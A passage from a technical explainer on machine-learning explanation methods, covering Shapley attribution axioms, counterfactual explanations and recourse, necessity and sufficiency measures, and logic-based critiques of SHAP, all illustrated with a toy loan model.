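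In their view, efficiency is the property that matters, because it ties the explanation to the quantity under study. The other axioms govern only how to summarise v, so they don't help in choosing it, and satisfying them doesn't make up for a poorly chosen v. In the copied shoe size example, income and shoe size contribute equally to every combination of features under conditional removal, so any rule that treats identical players alike gives them the same attribution, even though the formula uses only one of them.

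For a model x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with correlated features, Il Idrissi and colleagues show that conditional removal gives x₁ a Shapley value with extra terms that depend on the correlation. They prefer a different value function v, based on what they call oblique projections, which gives x₁ + x₁x₂/2 at any correlation. Marginal removal differs from this by only half the correlation. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) also changes the decomposition to allow for dependence between features that take a limited number of values. Its results match ordinary SHAP when the features are independent.

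A different way of summarizing contributions can sometimes help too. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider the model x₁ + x₂ with an unused feature x₃ whose correlation with x₁ is ρ. A Shapley division of the output's variance gives x₃ a share of ρ²/4, or about 20% when ρ is 0.9. Proportional marginal effects, a rule that weights contributions instead of dividing them equally, give x₁ and x₂ half each and x₃ nothing. This is an advantage for someone who wants to screen out unused features, although one example can't establish that the rule is better in general.

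Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that each of its axioms excludes something people would find hard to accept:

- Efficiency rules out the pure and full effects, whose totals miss the applicant's score. As *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) notes, weighted averages of marginal contributions always satisfy additivity and the null player axiom, but in general they lose efficiency and symmetry.
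- Symmetry rules out unequal shares of the +2. That amount exists only when both features are present, and v contains no reason to favour either of them.
- The null player axiom rules out the equal surplus rule, which gives each feature its pure effect and divides the remainder equally among all of them. In the loan model with three features, shoe size would get +2/3. *Aumann-SHAP* avoids this by using the rule only among the features that take part in an interaction, and compares several rules to see whether the ranking of features survives.
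- Additivity rules out sharing the −3 in proportion to the pure effects, which would give income −1.8 and savings −1.2. If a bank averaged the scores of two models, such a rule would not generally give the average of their explanations.

The reply is convincing for symmetry when the analyst knows nothing beyond v. If the analyst also knows that income causes savings, there is a reason to treat them differently, and the axiom is no longer convincing. Additivity is easier to give up. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* that the closely related requirement of linearity makes very different games indistinguishable. A second bank with the formula 2x₁ + x₂ would give the applicant the same score, −3, and the same Shapley values, −2 and −1. Yet the second bank would lend to her if her income alone became high, and the first would not.

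Li and colleagues propose nonlinear rules that keep the remaining axioms. When they tested these rules by adding features back in order of importance, the rules did better than Shapley variants that drop only efficiency. But any rule that reduces the values of all feature sets to one number per feature loses information, so a nonlinear rule will give the same attributions to other pairs of different models.

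Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. This applies better to the dispute over how to divide the +2 than to the numbers −3, −2 and +2 themselves, which follow from v without any rule for sharing. A bank could report all three numbers without dividing the overlap: low income took three points from the applicant, low savings took two, and the overlap gave two back. The second bank's report would then differ from the first, showing −2, −1 and no interaction.

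Reporting every interaction soon becomes impractical, since 20 features form 190 pairs as well as larger groups. *InstaSHAP* gives a test for whether single-feature scores are enough. The analyst trains a model with no interactions and checks whether it matches the original's accuracy. For the bank, the best such model is 3x₁ + 2x₂, which would lend to someone with high income and low savings, but the bank turns that person away.

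## What does a counterfactual explanation tell you?

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input for which the model gives a desired output. To find one, we start from that output and search for an input that produces it, whereas an attribution method keeps the input fixed and divides the output into a list of scores. According to *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), a counterfactual explanation answers why the model gave this output and not another one it might have given.

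### The search and its distance measure

Wachter and colleagues write the search as an optimisation problem:

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the model's output is from the desired output y′, and d measures how far the changed input x′ is from the original input x. The search finds the best x′ for one value of the weight λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. Unlike training, this search changes the input and keeps the model's parameters fixed.

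Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating d by dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of its values from their median, and adding up the results. A feature that varies a lot across the population can then change a lot without adding much to d. Adding absolute changes instead of squared ones also favours answers that change only a few features. In the loan model, income and savings each have a MAD of 1, so moving either from low to high adds 2 to d.

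| Change for the refused applicant | Score | Decision | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −3 | refusal | 0 |
| high income | −1 | refusal | 2 |
| high savings | −3 | refusal | 2 |
| high income and high savings | 7 | loan | 4 |

The applicant's only counterfactual changes both features. Changing her shoe size too would still get her the loan, but it would add to the distance without affecting the score.

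A poorly chosen target can still lead the search to a refusal. If the bank sets y′ to 0, the lowest score that gets a loan, the squared error is 1 for high income alone and 49 for both changes, so the search settles on high income alone, which is still refused. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) avoids this with a hinge loss, which stops penalising an output once it is safely past the threshold. For the loan scores, the hinge loss is 2 for high income alone and 0 for both changes.

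The distance measure can determine which inputs a counterfactual changes. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They then searched for changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search mostly changed the grade average, because grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores. It moved one student's average from 3.7 to −1.6 and another's from 2.7 to 8.4. With the MAD-weighted distance, the search left all five grade averages unchanged and changed the exam scores instead.

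For the two Black students, the search also changed race to white, which shows that the model's predictions for them depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it reveals only some of the features a decision depends on.

The closest counterfactual depends just as much on how distance is measured if income and savings can take any value between low and high. If changes in income and savings count equally, the closest point with a score of 0 has an income of 0.22 and savings of −0.28. If a change in income counts double, the closest point has an income of −0.13 and savings of 0.23. The first point requires more change in income and the second more in savings, even though the bank's formula is the same.

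### Several answers to one question

Two counterfactuals can also be equally close under the same distance. An applicant with high income and high savings gets the loan, but would lose it if either became low. Both changes have a distance of 2, so the distance can't determine which one is the explanation.

The explanation also depends on which algorithm generates it. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) reports that ten counterfactual algorithms gave widely varying explanations for one applicant in an Australian credit dataset. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) attributes such disagreement to different definitions of a minimal change. A bank can therefore choose the explanation that suits it without saying anything false about its model.

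The best counterfactual also depends on what the applicant wants to do. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that the counterfactuals that help people challenge a decision differ from those that help them get a better one. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know whether a different ethnicity would have changed the decision, even though she can't change her ethnicity. The number of counterfactuals needed for such a challenge grows exponentially with the number of features the bank may not be allowed to use.

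One response is to give people several different counterfactuals. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) explains the reasoning: a lender may never fully know an applicant's circumstances, but she can pick the option that fits them. Mothilal and colleagues' method, DiCE, searches for k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ together by minimising

(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

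The first two terms have the same roles as before. K is a table of similarities between the counterfactuals, with entries 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)), and its determinant, det(K), measures their diversity. For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on data about income, bail and two kinds of credit, asking for up to ten counterfactuals for each of 500 people. Nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were distinct and changed the model's decision, while simpler methods returned more duplicates or failures as more counterfactuals were requested. DiCE's counterfactuals were also more diverse but further from the original inputs, which is unavoidable because a method that looks for variety has to search more widely.

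Diverse counterfactuals help only if there are real alternatives under the model. If the refused applicant asks for two counterfactuals, DiCE's standard weights favour two that both have high income and high savings and differ only in shoe size. On the income data, DiCE generated a counterfactual for a 22-year-old single woman who had finished high school in which she became a 65-year-old married man with a master's degree, for whom the model would predict a high income.

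### From explanation to advice

Later methods add two kinds of constraint to exclude such answers. A plausibility constraint requires the changed input to be believable, for example by resembling people in the data. A feasibility constraint limits the changes to ones the person can make. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) combines closeness, diversity, plausibility and a preference for few changes in one loss function. DiCE lets users hold certain features constant or limit their range.

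Advice on how to reverse a decision is called recourse. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that even a list of permitted changes does not provide recourse, because changing one feature can affect others. They distinguish features that cannot change, such as race, from features that people can change directly, such as a bank balance, and features that change only as a result of other changes, such as a credit score.

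Their main example is a person with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The lender requires the salary plus five times the balance to reach $225,000, and this person has $200,000. The closest counterfactual adds $5,000 to the balance. But suppose people in this population save 30% of their salary. The method then works in three steps:

1. It infers what is particular to this person. Thirty per cent of the salary is $22,500, so $2,500 of the balance has another source.
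2. It changes the salary, say to $85,000.
3. It recalculates the balance as 30% of the new salary plus the same $2,500, which makes $28,000.

The new total is exactly $225,000. If effort is measured as a share of each feature's range, the $10,000 raise takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to the balance directly. The person ends up further from the starting point with less effort. If a better job also raised the loan applicant's savings, she too would need only one action, although her counterfactual lists two changes.

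Advice can also fail when it ignores how changing one feature changes others. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who move a rice paddy uphill because a counterfactual recommends a higher altitude. The air there is colder, so the predicted harvest may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing just the features a counterfactual lists is certain to produce that counterfactual only if those features don't affect any others.

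On German credit data, Karimi and colleagues' causal method advised one man to wait a year and borrow $800 less, while the closest counterfactual required him to wait six years. For 50 refused people, advice based on counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. Such advice could not have required less effort, because the causal method can choose the counterfactual's own changes if they are easiest. The size of the difference depends on the causal model, which Karimi and colleagues estimated with linear regressions on an assumed diagram of causes. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, though a later method achieves it with high probability from the diagram alone.

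Wachter and colleagues deliberately avoided causal models. They argued that such models are hard to build and that people also use counterfactuals to check their data for mistakes. This argument works for checking data, because mistyping an applicant's income doesn't change her savings, but it doesn't extend to advice about what she should do next.

### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

The same search can be used to fool a model. An adversarial example is an ordinary-looking input that the model gets wrong, such as a turtle that an image classifier labels a rifle. Wachter and colleagues described one kind of adversarial example as a counterfactual under another name, but noted that the usual methods make tiny changes to many pixels and often produce unrealistic images. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) consider counterfactuals and adversarial examples formally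 equivalent. In their view, the difference is in meaning, because people understand "higher income" but not a long list of changed pixels.

Freiesleben (2020) disagrees, arguing in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that the two differ. A classifier that never made a mistake would still have counterfactuals, such as the image of a 9 closest to a given image of a 3, but it would have no adversarial examples. He therefore defines an adversarial example as a nearby input that the model misclassifies. A counterfactual may be classified rightly or wrongly, but it must be the closest input with a different output. If it didn't have to be the closest, the applicant's explanation could include a new shoe size as if that had helped.

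Freiesleben's argument shows that the concepts differ, but the search can't be used to distinguish them because it uses only the model's outputs. Telling them apart requires knowing whether people with high income and high savings really repay their loans. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derive limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

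The problem is worst for images. Training images cover a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so the model is often unreliable on the nearest input with a different label. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, therefore compress the image into a short list of numbers and change those instead of changing the pixels directly. They adjust the numbers step by step until the image that a generative model produces from them gets a different prediction. For a handwritten 6 that a network had misclassified as 0, the method lengthened the stroke at the top left until the network classified it as 6. The method has no penalty for distance, so the counterfactual it finds may not be the closest one, and the images are only as realistic as the generative model can make them.

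### Nine axioms and five types

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, ask which properties a counterfactual method can have at once. They treat an explanation as a set of feature values, such as "high income and high savings", and assume that each feature has finitely many values. Their nine axioms are:

- Success: every input gets at least one explanation.
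- Non-Triviality: no explanation is empty.
- Equivalence: inputs with the same decision get the same explanations.
- Feasibility: an explanation contains only values that the input already has. (This is unrelated to what a person can do.)
- Coreness: it contains only values shared by all inputs with that decision.
- Sceptical Validity: the decision changes if exactly the features in the explanation change, whatever their new values.
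- Novelty: it contains only values that the input lacks.
- Strong Validity: every input with the values in the explanation gets a different decision from the original.
- Weak Validity: putting those values into the original input changes its decision.

Amgoud and Cooper prove that seven combinations of axioms are impossible. For example, no method can satisfy Success, Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Novelty together, because a non-empty explanation cannot consist of values that the input both has and lacks. All seven include Success, so a method can avoid every conflict if it may sometimes return no explanation.

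The compatible axioms lead to five types of counterfactual. A necessary reason lists values of the input whose absence would change the decision, while a sufficient reason lists values whose presence would change it. The table, which leaves out shoe size, gives the reasons for the applicant and for someone with high income and low savings, whom the bank also refuses.

| Type | Defining axioms | Low income, low savings | High income, low savings |
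|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Coreness, Non-Triviality | none | none |
| Sceptical necessary | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | low income and low savings | low savings |
| Global sufficient | Strong Validity | high income and high savings | high income and high savings |
| Sceptical sufficient | Novelty, Strong Validity | high income and high savings | none |
| Credulous sufficient | Novelty, Weak Validity | high income and high savings | high savings |

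The first row is empty because refused applicants have no value in common. The second person shows why Success, Novelty and Strong Validity conflict. High savings would get this person a loan only because they already have a high income. Other people with high savings get refused, so high savings alone cannot satisfy Strong Validity.

Nearly all existing methods, including those of Wachter et al. and Mothilal et al., give credulous sufficient reasons. Earlier work by Amgoud and a colleague gave global necessary reasons, and the other three types are new. This classification assumes each method solves its search problem exactly. The search with a target of 0, which stopped at a refusal, would fail even Weak Validity.

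Amgoud and Cooper suggest that necessary reasons, when they exist, suit people best because they are short and few. They base this on general findings that people prefer concise explanations, and they do not test the five types on users. A loan applicant may still prefer to hear what she needs rather than what she should no longer have.

The types also differ in how hard they are to compute. Suppose a model is a logical formula with n yes-or-no features. Checking that a proposed change alters the decision takes time proportional to n. Checking that no closer change would do so is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The same is true of finding a credulous sufficient reason, even one that need not be the closest, which is NP-hard. A sceptical sufficient reason is easy to find, because if reversing every feature changes the decision, the reversed values are such a reason.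 A bank can therefore easily show that its counterfactual works, but may struggle to prove that no smaller change would have worked for the applicant. Some of these problems are easier for certain models, such as decision trees.

Most of these methods describe a single changed input, so they don't show which of its other values matter. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) instead presents a method that returns a rule specifying which values to change, which to keep and which features can vary freely. For the person with high income and low savings, the rule is to raise savings and keep the high income, while shoe size can vary. In tests on tree ensembles and neural networks, these rules generally required no more changes than popular single-input methods did, and they guaranteed the new decision for every input they covered.

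## How are attributions and counterfactuals related?

The bank refuses everyone with low savings, so the applicant's low savings alone guarantee her refusal. Occlusion and the gradient still give her savings an attribution of zero, because they measure how her score changes when only her savings change. Since her income is low, she scores −3 whatever she has saved.

A feature value is sufficient for a decision if fixing it guarantees the decision, and necessary if changing it would change the decision. Low income is sufficient for the applicant's refusal, and so is low savings. Neither is necessary, because the bank would still refuse her for the other. Several research groups have used these two properties to connect attributions, which score features, with counterfactuals, which change them.

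The connection is easiest to see if the output is 1 for a refusal. Three quarters of all applicants are refused, and the probability of refusal rises to 1 once either of her low values is known. The table gives the values for income and then savings.

| Output | Pure effect | Shapley value | Full effect (occlusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −3, −2 | −2, −1 | −1, 0 |
| Refusal | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/8, 1/8 | 0, 0 |

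For a yes-or-no output, the pure effect measures a feature's sufficiency, which is the rise in the probability of refusal when we learn only her value for that feature. The full effect measures necessity, which is the probability that the decision would change if a random value replaced hers. The Shapley value mixes the two, and in this small model it is their mean.

The choice of output to explain therefore matters as much as the choice of method. When the output is the refusal, income no longer ranks above savings, because either low income or low savings is enough for a refusal.

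### Causes of a prediction

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, start from the theory of actual causality, which asks what caused a particular event. They treat the model's prediction as the event and the feature values as its possible causes. Two definitions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern do most of the work:

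- A value is a but-for cause if changing it alone changes the prediction.
- A value is an actual cause if there is some setting of the other features in which it makes the difference between this prediction and another.

No single feature is a but-for cause of the applicant's refusal. Her low income and low savings are both actual causes, because each would decide the outcome if the other value were high, while her shoe size is not a cause in either sense.

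The looser definition handles refusals with two independent grounds, but it distinguishes poorly between features. The paper's example is a model that outputs 1 when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. If all three features equal 1, all three are actual causes, although only x₁ is a but-for cause. None is sufficient on its own, since even x₁ contributes only 0.4.

An ideal explanation would be both necessary and sufficient, but real models seldom have one. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues therefore measure how often each property holds over a chosen set of contexts, meaning settings of the features:

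α = Pr(xⱼ = a is a cause of y* | xⱼ = a, y = y*)

β = Pr(y = y* | xⱼ ← a)

Here y* is the model's prediction, a is the feature's actual value, and the arrow means setting the feature to that value. β is 1 for low income and low savings, and 3/4 for small shoes, the same as the overall refusal rate.

Counterfactual methods look for changes that reverse a prediction, so they relate to α when it is defined with but-for causes. LIME relates to β. When the output and features are binary, the slope of LIME's fitted line estimates the difference in β between a feature's actual value and its alternative. SHAP also compares a feature's power to produce the output across settings of the other features. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues conclude that attribution methods emphasise sufficiency and counterfactual methods emphasise necessity, so a good explanation needs both.

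That division is too simple, because occlusion is an attribution method but measures necessity when the output is yes or no. SHAP also partly measures necessity, because it includes what a feature adds when all the others are already known. That is why the applicant's Shapley values for the refusal are 1/8 and not 1/4. The definitions also assume that any feature can change without affecting the others, and the paper leaves causal links between features to later work.

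### Testing the top-ranked features

The two measures take a lot of computation to calculate exactly, so Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues estimate them with counterfactual searches. The necessity of a feature is the share of requested counterfactuals that a search can find by changing that feature alone. Its sufficiency is the share found when every feature may change, minus the share found when this feature must stay fixed. For the applicant, with one counterfactual requested, income and savings each have a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1, while shoe size scores 0 on both.

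They applied these scores to the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest, for 200 people in each of three datasets. Adult-Income and LendingClub have 8 features each, and German-Credit has 20. They searched for counterfactuals using DiCE and a version of Wachter and colleagues' method, requesting one to eight per person.

On German-Credit, the necessity of each of the top three features never exceeded 50% and was often below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three produced almost all the requested counterfactuals. The pattern was the same but weaker on Adult-Income. LendingClub was different because one feature, the lender's grade for each loan, dominates the predictions. LIME ranked it first for 98% of people and SHAP for 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was nearly always enough to find one counterfactual, but not to find several.

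Sufficiency was near zero on Adult-Income and German-Credit because a search could hold any one of the top features fixed and still find the full number of counterfactuals. Even on LendingClub, the sufficiency of the top feature stayed below 20% when DiCE generated the counterfactuals.

These figures depend partly on how the tests were designed. The comparison on German-Credit sets a single feature against 17 others, which together have far more ways to reverse a decision. The sufficiency test is also strict because the search can change the other features by any amount, so a feature can matter a great deal and still fail. The scores also depend on the search algorithm. The version of Wachter and colleagues' method often failed to find several distinct counterfactuals on LendingClub, and each failure made the fixed feature look more sufficient.

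The experiments show that changing a highly ranked feature does not necessarily reverse the decision a person received. Among the top three features, lower-ranked ones were usually less necessary, so the rankings were not arbitrary. The main exception was LIME's second feature on Adult-Income, which was usually education. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) still uses the same two scores.

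### Scores made from counterfactuals

Counterfactuals can also produce an attribution directly. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues generate a set of counterfactuals and score each feature by the fraction of counterfactuals in which its value changed. They average these scores over sets ranging from one to eight counterfactuals.

The applicant needs to change only her income and savings, so a single counterfactual gives each of these a score of 1 and shoe size a score of 0. If she requests two counterfactuals from DiCE, however, it tends to return a pair that differ only in shoe size. Shoe size then gets a score of 1/2, although the bank's formula doesn't use it. The score counts all the changes the search made, which may include some that didn't affect the decision.

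On German-Credit, DiCE's scores had a correlation below 0.25, and sometimes negative, with those from LIME and SHAP. For 98% of the people tested, DiCE's top two features were the ones LIME ranked 13th and 18th. Scores from Wachter and colleagues' method, which has no term rewarding variety, agreed better with LIME and SHAP. Some of the disagreement therefore probably comes from DiCE's reward for varied answers rather than from the difference between necessity and sufficiency.

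The largest test used a neural network that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. Its 222 features are 13 measurements from triage (the first assessment of urgency), 9 demographic features and 200 possible complaints. LIME and SHAP were almost uncorrelated here, although they agreed well on the two smallest datasets.

These differences could change the conclusion of a fairness audit. LIME ranked the complaints above the demographic features, which would make the model look fair. DiCE and SHAP gave the demographic features more importance, and DiCE's counterfactuals showed that changing those features could alter a prediction. As Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues note, demographic details may be legitimate medical signals, so the finding should be investigated further but does not prove discrimination.

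LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as its first or second. For about 26% of patients, that third feature was the severity level assigned by the triage nurse. Sufficiency was again near zero. When the researchers asked for eight counterfactuals, the search found 68% of them whether or not a top-ranked feature was held fixed.

### Precision and recall

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021), define the two properties differently. They call any condition on an input a factor, such as "has low income", and measure

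PS(c, y) = P( f(z) = y | c(z) = 1 )

PN(c, y) = P( c(z) = 1 | f(z) = y )

where z is an input drawn from a chosen context and c(z) is 1 if the factor holds for it. If the factor were a test for the outcome, PS would be its precision and PN its recall. Among the bank's four kinds of applicant, everyone with low income gets a refusal, so the probability of sufficiency is 1. Two of the three kinds that the bank refuses have low income, so the probability of necessity is 2/3. Low savings have the same values. The two factors together cover every refusal, which gives the pair a necessity of 1.

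This meaning of necessity differs from the everyday one, which concerns what would have happened otherwise. Judea Pearl's older probability of necessity is the probability that someone with both the factor and the outcome would not have had the outcome without the factor. Low income is fully sufficient for refusal under all the definitions, but they give four different values for its necessity.

| Definition | Question about low income | Necessity |
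|---|---|---|
| But-for cause, for this applicant | Would high income alone get her the loan? | 0 |
| Pearl | What share of refused people with low income would get the loan with high income? | 1/2 |
| Watson and colleagues | What share of refused people have low income? | 2/3 |
| α with actual causes | For what share of refused people with low income could income be decisive at some level of savings? | 1 |

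The applicant needs the first answer. A bank that wants to know how many of its refusals one reason applies to can use the third. If low income is described only as "necessary" in a report, the word could mean any of the four.

*Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), which explains time-series predictions, also measures the probability that keeping the selected parts preserves a prediction while removing them changes it. For low income and low savings together, this joint probability is 1/4 if random draws replace the removed values. For low income alone, it is 0. The paper's probability of sufficiency is then undefined, because it considers only cases in which removing the selected part changes the prediction, and removing low income never does.

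Watson and colleagues use their definition to place several methods in one framework. For a yes-or-no output, they prove that SHAP's value function v(S) is the probability that the features in S are sufficient. A Shapley value is therefore the average amount a feature adds to that probability when it joins a set of other features. Anchors, a method that returns a rule such as "if income is low, refuse", requires the rule's precision to exceed a threshold, and that precision is also a probability of sufficiency. A counterfactual is the smallest change whose probability of sufficiency for the opposite outcome reaches a threshold.

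Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues associate counterfactuals with necessity, and Watson and colleagues associate them with sufficiency. Both are right, because they are describing different outcomes. High income and high savings are sufficient for the loan, so the applicant's low income and low savings, as a pair, are necessary for her refusal. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) makes a similar connection for binary concepts, where one probability can express both the sufficiency of the new value and the necessity of the old one.

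### Searching for sufficient sets

Watson and colleagues also built an algorithm, LENS, that looks for sets of features instead of scoring them one by one. The user supplies a context, a list of candidate factors, a preference order over them and a threshold for sufficiency. LENS checks the candidates from most to least preferred, keeps those that pass the threshold, and skips any candidate if it has already accepted a better version. It then reports how much of the outcome the accepted factors cover. With a threshold of 0.9, it would give the applicant two separate reasons, low income and low savings, with a combined necessity of 1.

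In tests on German credit data and spam emails, the best LENS sets of one to nine features were more sufficient than SHAP's top features at every size. This result was almost guaranteed because LENS selects sets by sufficiency and SHAP doesn't. The comparison with Anchors is more informative because both methods aim for the same sufficiency threshold. Anchors missed a threshold of 0.9 for 14 of 100 people, and LENS met it for all of them. LENS also found smaller changes than DiCE for most of 50 people in the Adult data.

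However, LENS has to consider every combination of features. Watson and colleagues accept this for moderate numbers of features and recommend grouping the raw inputs when there are more. For emails, they used parts such as the sender and subject line as features instead of single words.

One of their examples shows the opposite pattern to the applicant's. A model wrongly classified the film review "read book forget movie" as positive. Keeping "read", "forget" and "movie" was enough to preserve the mistake, and replacing any one of the three with a neutral word corrected it. The review therefore had one sufficient set of three words, each of them necessary, whereas the applicant has two values that are each sufficient and only one necessary set, which contains both.

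### Smallest guarantees and smallest changes

This reversal follows from a theorem in logic-based explanation, a field in which researchers prove statements about a model instead of estimating them from samples. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features that can change the decision when only those features vary. "Smallest" means no feature can be removed from the set, so one explanation may contain more features than another.

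| Applicant | Decision | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| low income, low savings | refusal | {income}, {savings} | {income, savings} |
| high income, low savings | refusal | {savings} | {savings} |
| high income, high savings | loan | {income, savings} | {income}, {savings} |

Each family consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other. A hitting set shares at least one feature with every set in a family, and it is minimal if removing any feature breaks this property. For the refused applicant, {income} and {savings} each hit {income, savings}, and {income, savings} is the only minimal set that hits both {income} and {savings}.

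If we fix some features but none from one of the contrastive explanations, all the features in that explanation are free to vary and can change the decision, so the fixed features don't guarantee it. If we fix at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, the free features can't change the decision, so the fixed features guarantee it.

Someone with all the sufficient sets can therefore work out all the sets that could reverse the decision, and vice versa. A feature that appears in no abductive explanation appears in no contrastive one either. However, the theorem applies only to the complete families of explanations, so if the bank tells the applicant only that low income guarantees a refusal, she can't infer that she must also raise her savings.

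A contrastive explanation names the features to change but promises only that some new values will work. Ignatiev and colleagues use the link between the two families to turn it into one of their guaranteed rules:

1. They find a contrastive explanation and a changed input that gets a different decision.
2. They find an abductive explanation for the new decision that includes every changed feature. They prove that one always exists.
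3. Their rule changes the features in the first explanation and keeps the other features in the second.

For the refused applicant, the changed input has high income and high savings. These two values also guarantee the loan, so nothing else has to stay the same, and her shoe size can vary.

They tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, once with ensembles of decision trees and once with neural networks. It finished every time, taking an average of 2.1 seconds for the trees and 0.3 seconds for the networks. The rules changed about two features on average, and they changed no more features than DiCE did in 87% of the comparisons for trees and 80% for networks. On average, 58% of the features were free to vary for trees but only 17% for networks. The guarantee is therefore much narrower for networks, even though these had only two hidden layers, with 16 and 8 units.

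Ignatiev and colleagues also added abductive explanations to counterfactuals that DiCE had already generated. In 23% of cases for trees and 9% for networks, the explanation left out at least one feature that DiCE had changed, so the new decision did not depend on that change. Listing all the closest counterfactuals was much harder than finding one rule. For the trees, this search exceeded a five-minute limit in 428 cases.

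### Does SHAP credit the wrong features?

The logical definitions also provide a standard for judging attributions. A feature is irrelevant to a decision if it appears in no abductive explanation. Marques-Silva and Huang argued in 2024, and again with Létoffé in *The Explanation Game* (2025), that exact SHAP scores can give the most importance to irrelevant features and none to decisive ones. Because these scores are exact, the fault is in their definition, not in the software that approximates them.

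*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example with two features, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, it outputs −1/2 when x₂ = 0 and 3/2 when x₂ = 1. The prediction to be explained is the output of 1 when both features are 1. Fixing x₁ = 1 guarantees this output, so x₂ is irrelevant, but the average outputs make x₂ look relevant.

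| What is known | Average output |
|---|---|
| nothing | 3/4 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 5/4 |
| both | 1 |

x₁ raises the average by 1/4 if it comes first and lowers it by 1/4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. The irrelevant x₂ raises the average by 1/2 if it comes first and doesn't change it if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1/4.

This model was designed to produce the problem, but *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) proves that arbitrarily many yes-or-no classifiers have problems of this kind. The paper also constructs such models with continuous outputs, including some whose output cannot change abruptly. In one family of examples, the decisive feature always gets a score of 0, while the irrelevant feature's score can be arbitrarily large. Smoothness therefore doesn't prevent the problem, but these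 results don't show how often it occurs in models trained on real data.

The loan model contains a milder case. Someone with high income and low savings is refused. Their low savings alone guarantee the refusal, so income is logically irrelevant, yet the Shapley values for the refusal are −1/8 for income and 3/8 for savings. Income's value is negative because high income lowers the probability of refusal from 3/4 to 1/2 when savings are unknown. High income also means that this person could get the loan by saving more, so a logically irrelevant feature can still matter to the person who receives the explanation.

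The same defence applies to the two-feature example. Learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output, and SHAP divides the output's difference from the average, not responsibility for its exact value of 1. But the critics are right that a reader who takes a score of 0 to mean "no influence" will draw a false conclusion about x₁.

### Replacing the value function

Létoffé and colleagues argue in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* that the problem comes from using average outputs as the value function, not from the Shapley value itself, and that other value functions avoid it. The criticism came from the same group, so the paper is more a correction of their opponents' method than a defence of it.

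Their mildest change replaces the model's output with 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes. This is like explaining the applicant's refusal instead of her score. In the two-feature example, the change gives x₁ a score of 1/2 and x₂ a score of 0. In a test on six small decision trees taken from the earlier criticism, the usual SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and the modified version never did. But the change cannot help if the model's output is already yes or no, so the person with high income and low savings would still get −1/8 for income.

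A stronger change removes averages altogether:

vₐ(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the decision, and 0 otherwise.

The refused applicant's scores are then 1/2 for income, 1/2 for savings and 0 for shoe size. For the person with high income and low savings, the scores are 0 for income and 1 for savings. Létoffé and colleagues prove that, with this value function, a feature gets a score of 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

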